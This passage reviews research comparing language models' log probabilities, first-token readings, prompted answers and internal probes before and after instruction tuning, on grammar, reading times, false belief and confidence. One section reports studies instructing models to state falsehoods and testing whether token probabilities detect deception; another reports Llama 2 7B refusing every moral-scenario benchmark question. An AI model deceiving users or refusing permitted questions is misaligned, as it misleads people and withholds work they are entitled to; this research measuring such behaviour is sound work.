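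### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The plausibility tests used small models from 2023. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested grammar in larger, newer models. For each of the 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, they generated new pairs with common, rare and very rare words. One of the pairs with rarer words is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

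They scored the pairs in three ways. The first compares the log probabilities of the two bare sentences. The second does the same after placing each sentence below the line "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." The third asks the model whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The model is right if this share is higher for the grammatical sentence.

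| Model | Bare sentence, base → tuned | With framing line, base → tuned | Yes or No, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% → 58.9% | 80.0% → 66.2% | 81.1% → 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% → 76.4% | 79.9% → 81.1% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% → 75.2% | 79.5% → 78.0% | 85.9% → 87.2% |

Gemma 4 lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance (50%) on bare sentences, and the framing line restored only part of it. But the tuned model had the highest score when asked for a Yes or No, so it can still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although its log probabilities on bare sentences have become a poor measure of that ability.

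The other two models hardly changed. White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy on bare sentences, but in their own results Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by about one point, falling slightly on common words and improving on rarer ones. Results from these three large models suggest that tuning can ruin this readout but often doesn't.

The comparison of bare sentences also isolates the effect of training better than the Yes-or-No comparison, in which the tuned models received the question in their chat template and the base models received it as plain text. The Yes-or-No gains therefore combine the effects of training and format.

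Three native English speakers checked 720 pairs, including some from the original BLiMP. At least two chose the intended sentence in 82% of cases. In most of the others, they were undecided, often because they didn't know the words. Some errors on the rarest pairs therefore come from unclear pairs, but this cannot explain Gemma 4's fall, since its base version was tested on the same pairs.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found a more general decline. They used 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages that test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. In English, for example, "The points system acts as a guide" is paired with "The points system act as a guide". They compared the log probabilities of the two sentences, and separately asked the models which sentence was correct, 1 or 2. The table gives accuracy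 averaged over the languages for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Log probability, base → tuned | Asked for 1 or 2, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2% → 79.5% | 73.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6% → 76.1% | 84.4% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9% → 79.2% | 54.5% → 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4% → 78.1% | 71.4% → 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5% → 82.4% | 81.9% → 80.5% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7% → 74.6% | 55.0% → 54.8% |

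Accuracy measured by log probabilities fell after tuning in all six families, and Gemma 4 again lost the most. However, Chen and Jumelet scored each model in its usual format, with a chat template for the tuned models and plain text for the base models, so part of the drop may come from the template.

Accuracy fell both in languages with a lot of training data and in those with little. In the seven languages with the most web text, the average fell from 97.9% to 94.5%, and in the 36 with the least it fell from 65.3% to 62.5%. Accuracy had less room to fall in the second group because the base models were already much closer to chance. When Chen and Jumelet compared items that the base model had solved by equal margins, the odds of the tuned model getting an item wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least text.

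### Changes that cancel within a pair, and changes that do not

If post-training changes the log probability of the better sentence in a pair by a and that of the worse one by b, the gap between them changes by a − b. An equal fall in both sentences therefore leaves the gap unchanged. Such a fall might occur because bare sentences resemble user text, which the model wasn't trained to predict during post-training. The log probability of a single sentence includes the whole fall, which can distort results when a researcher sets a cut-off for single sentences or compares sentences about unrelated events, unless every sentence shifts by the same amount.

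Comparing sentences in pairs largely cancels the effect of rare words. In the base models that White and Arase tested, the average log probability per word was 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones, a difference of about 20 for an eight-word sentence. Accuracy on the pairs was only 1.5 points lower.

People give a sentence a low rating if it is ungrammatical, but also if it describes something odd. Hu and colleagues show that subtracting the ratings of two sentences with the same message cancels the effect of oddness, just as subtracting their log probabilities does. They predicted that the difference in ratings would correlate with the difference in log probability, and found that it did for sentence pairs from English linguistics articles and a Chinese textbook. In English the correlation weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, while the Chinese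 data showed no clear trend. They tested only base models, so the correlation still needs to be checked after post-training.

The cancellation fails when a and b differ, as appears to happen with Gemma 4. Its average gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences fell only from about 2.75 to 2.33, while its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 58.9%. A pure change of scale would not have changed the accuracy. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply that their spread almost tripled. Tuning seems to have added large differences between the paired sentences that have little to do with grammar.

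Added noise of this kind should reverse the pairs with small gaps first. Chen and Jumelet's results for Gemma 4 fit this prediction. Among the pairs that the base model got right, the median gap was 5.0 for those the tuned model got wrong and 8.0 for those it still got right. Gap size predicted which pairs the tuned model would get wrong with an AUC of 0.675 in Gemma 4 and up to 0.821 in the other families, so it explains a good part of the losses but not all. The prediction also fits the plausibility results, where the only large fall was on the hardest set.

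Noise would turn some wrong answers into right ones as well.

| Gemma 4 31B | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 78.2% | 14.5% |
| Base model wrong | 2.9% | 4.5% |

About five times as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but the base model started with far more right answers. About 16% of its right answers became wrong, and 39% of its wrong answers became right. The net loss of 11.6 points therefore understates how many answers changed. This matters to linguists studying how a model handles one particular construction, because an average over thousands of pairs can look stable even when the answers to many of those pairs have changed.

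### Asking the model directly

If tuning has disturbed the log probabilities, researchers can prompt the model for its judgements instead. *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods. According to Kauf and colleagues, it used four sets of minimal pairs and found that direct probabilities were on average the better measure of models' knowledge of syntax and meaning. A wrong answer to a prompt may come from misunderstanding the question or from the form of the reply.

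Kauf and colleagues adapted those prompts to ask about plausibility. The table shows Mistral's results on the hardest set, in which roles are reversed, as in "The boy tutored the nanny".

| Readout | Guessing | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence, 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Judge each sentence, Yes or No | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

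The tuned Mistral did better with the first prompt than either version did with log probabilities. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt in the study, even though their log probabilities ranked most pairs correctly. So a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

The scoring method also contributes to the low scores in the last row. To get a pair right, the model had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the plausible sentence, and "No" a higher probability than "Yes" for the implausible one. A model that favors "Yes" for both sentences fails, even if it gives "Yes" a higher probability for the plausible sentence than for the implausible one. Chen and Jumelet note that a 2023 study by Dentella and others found this bias toward "Yes" in models' answers to questions about grammar.

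White and Arase avoided this problem by comparing the probability of "Yes" between the two sentences, so that a general leaning toward either answer cancels. This makes a large difference for base models. In the base Gemma 4 31B, the probability of "Yes" was on average only 0.06 to 0.08 higher for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones, yet the grammatical sentence had the higher probability in 81.1% of pairs. Tuning widened the average difference to between 0.41 and 0.45. Accuracy rose much less than that widening suggests, because the base model's answer probabilities already contained much of the information.

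Smaller models may gain nothing from the question format. Gemma 4 E4B, a small base model, scored 77.3% on bare sentences but 52.9%, barely above guessing, on the Yes-or-No question. Tuning lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 77.9% to 73.9% on bare sentences and from 81.7% to 78.7% on the question.

The two readouts also give different results about what is difficult. White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones in pairs that test whether a verb can appear without an object. The base models' accuracy on the Yes-or-No question fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. Their accuracy on log probabilities, which had started 20 points lower, fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. The log-probability readout was too weak to show the trouble that rare verbs cause here, so relying on it alone would be misleading.

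According to Chen and Jumelet, a 2025 study by Song and others tested models on the same English minimal pairs in two ways, by asking them and by comparing log probabilities. It found that post-trained models have grammatical knowledge that their chat answers do not show. Chen and Jumelet extended the comparison to 101 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 22 points higher with log probabilities than with asking. It was about 20 points higher in TinyAya, but 6 points lower in Gemma 4.

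Most of this knowledge was already hidden before post-training. Base models also did worse when asked directly than when scored by log probabilities, and the languages with a large difference before tuning tended to have one afterwards, with a correlation of 0.60. The difference shrank with scale. In the seven best-resourced languages, it fell from 47 points in the 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 to 7 points in the 27-billion-parameter base version. An older finding that log probabilities outperform direct questions may therefore not hold for a large recent model, especially if tuning has damaged its log probabilities.

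### Surprisal and reading times

Reading times test the probabilities of single words in ordinary text. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, used two collections of English texts. The Dundee Corpus records how long readers' eyes first rest on each word. For the Natural Stories Corpus, people read one word at a time at their own pace. The researchers averaged each word's reading time over readers and fitted a regression of the form

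reading time = b₀ + b₁ · surprisal + effects of word length, word frequency and the two preceding words

They fitted the regression again without the current word's surprisal. The readout's score is the difference in log-likelihood per word between the two regressions, which measures how much surprisal helps predict the reading times. They excluded the first word of every sentence because tuned models tend to assign high probability to a stock phrase there, such as "Sure, here is my answer".

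The regression estimates b₀ and b₁ separately for each model, so adding a constant to every surprisal, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the score unchanged. If tuning changes the score, it has changed how surprising words are relative to one another.

In the table, a higher score means a better prediction of reading times, on the paper's own scale. Perplexity is for the Dundee texts.

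| Model | Score on Dundee, base → tuned | Score on Natural Stories, base → tuned | Perplexity, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 | 76 → 153 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 | 75 → 123 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 | 78 → 112 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 | 98 → 132 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 | 78 → 93 |

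The score rose in eight of these ten comparisons. It fell in all four comparisons between OpenAI's base model davinci-002 and two GPT-3.5 models, but these are weaker evidence because at least one of the GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002, came from a different base model. So surprisal from tuned models does not generally predict reading times worse than surprisal from their own base models.

The evidence against tuned models comes from a wider comparison. Base models that predict text less accurately tend to predict reading times better. The smallest GPT-2 scored 15.23 on Dundee and 15.61 on Natural Stories, well above every model in the table. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that large models predict the next word better than human readers do, so they no longer assign low probabilities to the words that slow people down. They fitted a line to the base models' scores and perplexities and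 checked where the tuned models fell relative to it.

The line predicts a higher reading-time score at higher perplexity. Tuning raised both, but it raised the score by less than the line predicts. Of 34 combinations of tuned model, corpus and measure, 32 fell below the line. On Natural Stories, for example, the tuned Llama 2 7B scored 7.07 and the base model OPT 2.7B scored 11.66, although both had a perplexity of about 64. The tendency is consistent, but the 34 results are not independent, because they share a few models and two sets of texts. The paper's probability of getting such a result by chance, less than one in ten million, is therefore too small.

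A tuned model can fall below the line even if tuning did not make its surprisal a worse predictor. Small models have a high perplexity because they know less about language, which seems to bring them closer to human readers. Tuned models have a higher perplexity than their base models because their probabilities have moved away from ordinary text, and this shift doesn't bring the same benefit.

The study's other measures are two kinds of entropy. Ordinary entropy predicted reading times better after tuning in only three of the ten comparisons within the Llama 2 and Falcon pairs, and a variant that gives more weight to unlikely words did so in four. Tuning may harm predictions from entropy more than those from surprisal because sharpening directly changes the spread of the probabilities, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

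Kuribayashi and colleagues prompted the tuned models to complete each sentence in particular ways, for instance with grammar as simple as possible, but 448 of 468 results still lay below the line for base models. Requests for simple language gave better scores than requests for complex language, which may mean that the models' probabilities usually favor more elaborate continuations than readers expect.

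They also asked tuned models to list a sentence's words in order of reading effort. These lists correlated with actual reading times at −0.04 to 0.12, while surprisal from the same models correlated at 0.16 to 0.32. Stating how hard a word is to read seems to be a different ability from predicting the word. Among the models tested, a small base model is still the best choice for predicting reading times, even where tuning has improved a large one.

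### What a character in a story believes

Psychologists use false-belief tests to study whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave such a test to 41 models, both base and instruction-tuned. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. Marta then moves it to the fridge. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers measured the log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" as the next word. A positive value counts as "garage", the right answer here. In the true-belief version, David sees Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge".

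Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions. Half the versions replaced "thinks" with an action, such as looking for the object. The order in which the story mentioned the two places also varied, so a model could not succeed by always naming the last one.

The models averaged 56.4%, the best reached 74.5% and people scored 82.7%. Larger models did better. Once Trott and colleagues controlled for model size and the amount of training text, instruction tuning did not significantly predict accuracy. Nor did it predict how closely a model's log-odds matched people's answers. The 21 tuned models averaged slightly higher when the researchers used the chat template and turned the last sentence into a question (62.0%) than with plain completion (59.4%).

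*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used the same stories with 17 models and reported that instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a right answer by an estimated 0.33, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. But the paper's regression lets the effect vary with the type of question, and its coefficients suggest that this gain applies to false-belief questions with "thinks". The two results can both be right, because Trott and colleagues averaged over all types, and a loss on one type could cancel a gain on another.

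The word "thinks" has a strong effect of its own, which is clear in the base versions of OLMo 2, a fully open model family. The table converts their accuracies into how often each model chose the object's original place (the garage in David's story), which is correct for a false belief and incorrect for a true one.

| OLMo 2 base model | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | Action, false belief | Action, true belief |
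|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

When the sentence uses "thinks", the 13B model gets 94% of the false-belief versions right, but it also names the original place in 81% of the true-belief versions, where the character knows about the move. The verb mainly makes the model more likely to name the original place, whatever the character knows. When the sentence describes an action instead, the model gets only 54% of the false-belief versions right, although its answers depend far more on what the character saw. Both studies suggest that the association between "thinks" and false belief comes from ordinary language, because people often write "he thinks" when the belief is uncertain or wrong. Trott and colleagues found a similar bias in people.

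OLMo 2's public checkpoints also show when these abilities appeared. The 7B model exceeded 80% on BLiMP's grammar pairs within 25 billion training tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief test, and even then its results fluctuated. The contrast between "thinks" and an action was already present at the end of pretraining, so post-training did not cause it.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then improved the smaller OLMo 2 models somewhat on false beliefs. True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell clearly in the 32B model and, on questions with an action, in the 1B model. The 32B model's accuracy could have fallen because the model shifted further toward the original place or because it became less sensitive to what the character saw. An AUC computed from the log-odds could distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports one.

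An experiment on the tuned 7B model shows that such a shift can occur without changing the story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations for "thinks" and for an action, then added it to the activations while the model processed stories that ended with an action. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as it would if the added difference had pushed the answers toward the original place in both cases.

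## Comparisons between first-token readings and written answers

In the tests of grammar and false belief, researchers supplied all the text before the word they measured. When a chat model answers a question, it generates its own opening, so the relevant word may appear at the start, later in the reply or not at all. Researchers who use the standard multiple-choice readout still look for the answer in the reply's first token.

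### A letter at the first position

In a first-token reading, the prompt contains a question with options A to D and ends with the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. The researcher runs the model once, takes the probabilities of the four letters as the next token, and divides each by their sum. The letter with the largest share counts as the model's answer, and its share counts as the model's confidence. This method takes little compute, and nobody has to interpret any text.

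With a base model, the prompt usually ends in "Answer:", and few continuations other than a letter make sense there. A chat model can open its reply in many ways. Here is an invented example:

| First token | Probability | Answer in the full reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | C in 80% of cases, A in 10%, B and D in 5% each |
| "I" (as in "I can't answer that") | 0.08 | None |
| "A" | 0.012 | A |
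| "B" | 0.005 | B |
| "C" | 0.002 | C |
| "D" | 0.001 | D |

The four letters have a combined probability of 0.02. Dividing each letter's probability by that total gives A 60% and C 10%. Yet a user would get C in 72% of replies (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.002), A in about 10% and a refusal in 8%. The readout measures which answer the model gives when it opens with a bare letter, which this model does in only 2% of its replies. Its answers in those replies may differ from its answers in the rest. Reinforcement learning does little to make them match, because the model rarely generates such replies during training and so rarely gets feedback on them.

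### How often the letter and the text disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the most probable letter differs from the answer in the written reply. They tested six chat models and used trained classifiers to extract the answers from the text. These are their results on MMLU, with prompts that asked for a single letter and nothing else:

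| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

On 414 opinion questions from American surveys, the first-token reading and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the family, and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Two random guesses among four options would disagree 75% of the time, so the 7B model's two readings were only loosely related.

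Refusals caused much of the mismatch on opinions. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the questions, although a considerable mismatch remained in replies without a refusal. The same model refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, while its first-token letters still earned some points. The written answers show what a user would see, but the first-token letters may be a better measure of what the model knows.

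First-token readings also depend strongly on the prompt's format. When the instructions included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading of Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time. It was C only 32% of the time when the instructions asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, even with the sample.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are more stable than first-token answers. They shuffled the options repeatedly and computed the entropy of the answers. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits with first tokens and 0.68 with written answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which has a low mismatch rate, it was 0.52 with both. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers were also less biased toward particular letters than first-token answers, even after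 the researchers corrected the first-token probabilities for this bias.

A stable reading isn't necessarily valid, since a model that refuses every opinion question looks perfectly consistent. But accuracy also favors written answers. Gemma 7B, with a mismatch rate of 56.8%, scored 50.8% on MMLU with written answers and 30.2% with first tokens, not far above guessing. Because this model usually began its replies with "Answer:", Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried reading its third token, which was slightly more robust than the first but less robust than the written answer.

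### What the leftover probability is worth

Results from newer models show that the letter probabilities can be meaningful even when the model is about to write something else. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the most probable first token was a valid letter, both at the start of the reply and after an answer stem, a phrase that the researchers inserted there ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:"). They calculated accuracy by comparing only the letters' probabilities, as in the standard readout.

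| Model, on MMLU | Top token is a letter, without → with stem | Accuracy, without → with stem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without the stem, Llama 3.1 8B favoured an opening other than an answer letter on nine questions out of ten, yet the most probable letter was still correct 63.1% of the time. The probability left for the letters held most of the information that the stem made available. In Gemma 2 9B it held very little, and adding the stem raised accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%. Cappelletti and colleagues also point out that a letter may not be the model's answer even when it is the most probable first token, since "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C".

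*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in the same three Qwen3 models. In the first task, the models had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a reading-comprehension question correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In 118 of 120 cases, the 4B model's most probable first token was a letter, because the model answered the quoted question before making its forecast. The median total probability of the five permitted numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing each number's probability by that total still produces a normal-looking forecast.

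The second task used P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct. By default, the library lm-polygraph computes it from the probability of "True" alone, at a position where these models were about to write a letter instead. This default score was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers, with AUCs of 0.503 on MMLU and 0.473 on TriviaQA. Guo and colleagues also compared "True" with "False" at the same position, and tried a stem.

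| AUC, average of three Qwen3 models | Forecast | P(True), MMLU | P(True), TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted answers compared at the first position | 0.493 | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Permitted answers compared after a stem | 0.615 | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was no more than about 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU, but their ratio ranked answers about as well as the reading after the stem. The probability of "True" alone also depends on how likely the model is to abandon the letter format, which probably varies between questions and cancels in the ratio. In the forecasting task, even the ratio was useless. A tiny combined probability therefore suggests that a reading may have failed, but only checking the reading against the target can show whether it did.

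Some failures had trivial causes. The chat templates of Mistral and Falcon leave out a space before the reply, so on about half the items the most probable first token was that space. In Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, which made them indistinguishable at the first position.

Written answers aren't always the better choice, either. When Guo and colleagues took the forecast from the number that the models went on to write, the average AUC over the Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B was 0.077 lower than with probabilities after the stem. Qwen3 14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages. Its probabilities could still vary between passages when the written number did not. (Even after the stem, the forecasts had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.)

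### Reading the token where the answer begins

The probability a chat model gives to the first token of its reply can be nearly unrelated to whether the final answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Forcing the reply to begin with any of these 20 tokens hardly changed how often the final answer was right. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its less probable first tokens led to right answers less often, so tuning had removed most of the connection between a first token's probability and its success.

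Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip such openings. They let the model write its answer once, pass over spaces, punctuation and phrases such as "Answer:", and read the distribution at the first token that carries content. From the 100 most probable tokens there, rescaled to sum to 1, they compute

confidence = 1 − H/ln 100

where H is the entropy. The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0.85 if two tokens share it equally. They tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 1,000 short factual questions from each of two datasets. The main baselines sampled ten more replies and measured how many agreed with the first.

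| AUC for right against wrong answers | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first content token | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in exact wording among samples | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The advantage over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that one reading at the right token does about as well as eleven replies. This fits the earlier point that a few samples miss differences between probabilities close to 1. But the baselines don't include the same entropy measured at the start of the reply, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of position contributed.

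First-token probabilities are less informative when a model is confidently wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines cases where a model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began with a wrong token. In base models, the wrong token's probability averaged about 0.30 at every size, from 0.26 in the 1B Llama to 0.33 in the 70B version. In instruction-tuned models, it rose with size. Results from 8B models may therefore overstate how reliable first-token readings are in larger ones.

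A researcher can also avoid choosing a position by averaging the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* on models from the same three families. The AUC was between 0.650 and 0.714 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and between 0.717 and about 0.83 on TriviaQA. Nguyen compared this method with two main alternatives. One was a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions to predict from the question alone whether the model would succeed. The other was to ask the model beforehand whether it was confident that it could answer, and compare "YES" with "NO" at the first position.

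| Average AUC over three models | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| "YES" against "NO" before answering | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Trained classifier | 0.662 | 0.546 |

The classifier had learned which MMLU-Pro questions were hard, and this barely helped on TriviaQA. The first-position reading did worse than the average on both datasets, though it was also based on a different question and taken before there was an answer to assess. The MMLU-Pro scores are somewhat noisy. Automatic extraction found no letter in 74% to 97% of the replies, so another model had to grade them, and two such graders disagreed on 13% of a sample of 100.

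Averaging log-probabilities across a reply also has a weakness, because each token of a stock phrase counts as much as a token of the answer. Suppose every token of wording has a probability of 0.99. A ten-token reply whose one content token has a probability of 0.6 has an average log-probability of −0.060. A thirty-token reply whose one content token has a probability of 0.3 averages −0.050, so the less certain answer looks more confident.

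### Before and after the reasoning

A reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning, before it has produced an answer. Researchers can turn off the reasoning or insert opening words that force an immediate answer, but they then measure the answer the model would give without reasoning.

A first-token reading taken before a model reasons can be very different from the answer it reaches afterwards. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models invented classes of protein, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and a series of results. Bayes' rule determines the correct probability of every class. Without reasoning, recent models often identified the likeliest class but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the same models were almost exactly right in the simpler version of the task. The models reported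 whole distributions on request, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about first-token readings. A direct test would take the same token reading before and after reasoning on the same questions.

A reading after the reasoning has the opposite problem. It gives the probability of the answer given one particular piece of working, while the model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the working it might have written:

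P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) · P(answer | reasoning)

If six of ten attempts conclude B and four conclude C, the model may give the final letter a probability of 99% in every attempt, even though its overall probability for B is about 60%. Yaldiz and colleagues saw this near-certainty at the decision token. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three other models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 100 two-option ethical dilemmas. The tokens of the final answer had an average probability of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for those of the reasoning.

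### Token probabilities when a model has orders to lie

If token probabilities reflected a model's confidence that its statements are true, they should fall when it states a falsehood. Asad and colleagues instructed the same three models to give factually incorrect answers to the dilemmas, using three versions of the instruction that differed in how convincing the answer should sound. The arrows point from the value under the neutral instruction to the range of values across these three versions.

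| Model | Average probability, whole response | Average probability, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.631 → 0.648–0.670 | 0.973 → 0.767–0.853 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.736 → 0.668–0.689 | 0.975 → 0.965–0.970 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.672 → 0.643–0.656 | 0.942 → 0.940–0.946 |

Over the whole response, the probabilities fell in two models and rose in Qwen, although one of Qwen's three increases could be due to chance. In the final answer, Qwen's probabilities fell clearly and those of the other two models hardly changed. A researcher who had tested only one model, or only one part of the response, could have reported either a rise or a fall as a sign of lying. Qwen's fall may be partly an artefact, because the researchers could locate the final answer in 94% of its neutral responses but in only 72% to 82% of the false ones.

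Token probabilities were also unreliable for detecting deception that models had not been told to produce. On two benchmarks that pressured models to mislead, low average token probability identified deceptive responses with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.75. For Qwen and GLM, asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct worked better on both benchmarks, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.88. For GPT-OSS, token probability worked better on one benchmark, but the model produced only about 30 deceptive responses there.

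### Which commercial models still return log probabilities

Outside researchers can take these readings from a closed model only if its API returns token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, consistently found the answer labels among those 20. A list of 20 would often be too short to compare very unlikely tokens, such as "True" and "False" when their combined probability is 10⁻¹⁰.

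Access to log probabilities has since narrowed. OpenAI warns in its current API reference, whose example request uses GPT-6.2 Astra, that reasoning models may not support every parameter. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's forum, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some. A reply in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The developer who started that thread had used log probabilities to measure confidence and lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

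Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users later reported that requests for log probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped working and now returned an unsupported-feature error (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). According to a forum post by J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return log probabilities, but the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These are users' observations, and support has changed without much notice.

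When a model's token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can still estimate an answer's probability by sampling many replies. Sampling also averages over the different reasoning the model may write before answering, which a single first-token reading cannot do, but it takes far more compute.

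## Comparisons between answers and internal representations

If a model's log-odds fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, the model may lack the information, or it may represent it internally but not use it in the answer. With open models, researchers can tell these cases apart by training a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's activations. If the probe separates right answers from wrong ones and the log-odds do not, the model represents the information but does not use it in its answer.

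Laubrock used this comparison to study whether post-training changes the representation or the readout. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The correct answer is known for every text, and the prompt contains the whole text, so the model doesn't need to recall any facts. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 238 textbook summaries. The readout was the log-odds of "KI" (AI) over "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options. Base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt.

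### Sensitivity below zero

Laubrock measures sensitivity with d′, a quantity from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If the readings for AI texts and human texts form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives 1, and 0.24 gives −1.

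Shifting the threshold keeps the readings in the same order, so it leaves d′ unchanged. A d′ reliably below zero means that human texts usually get a higher "AI" reading than AI texts do, and shifting the threshold can't cause or fix that.

A pilot test with commercial models produced both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written. Its confidence ratings still mostly ordered the messages correctly, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, so its main problem was the threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings tended to order the messages backwards, with AUCs from 0.20 to 0.34.

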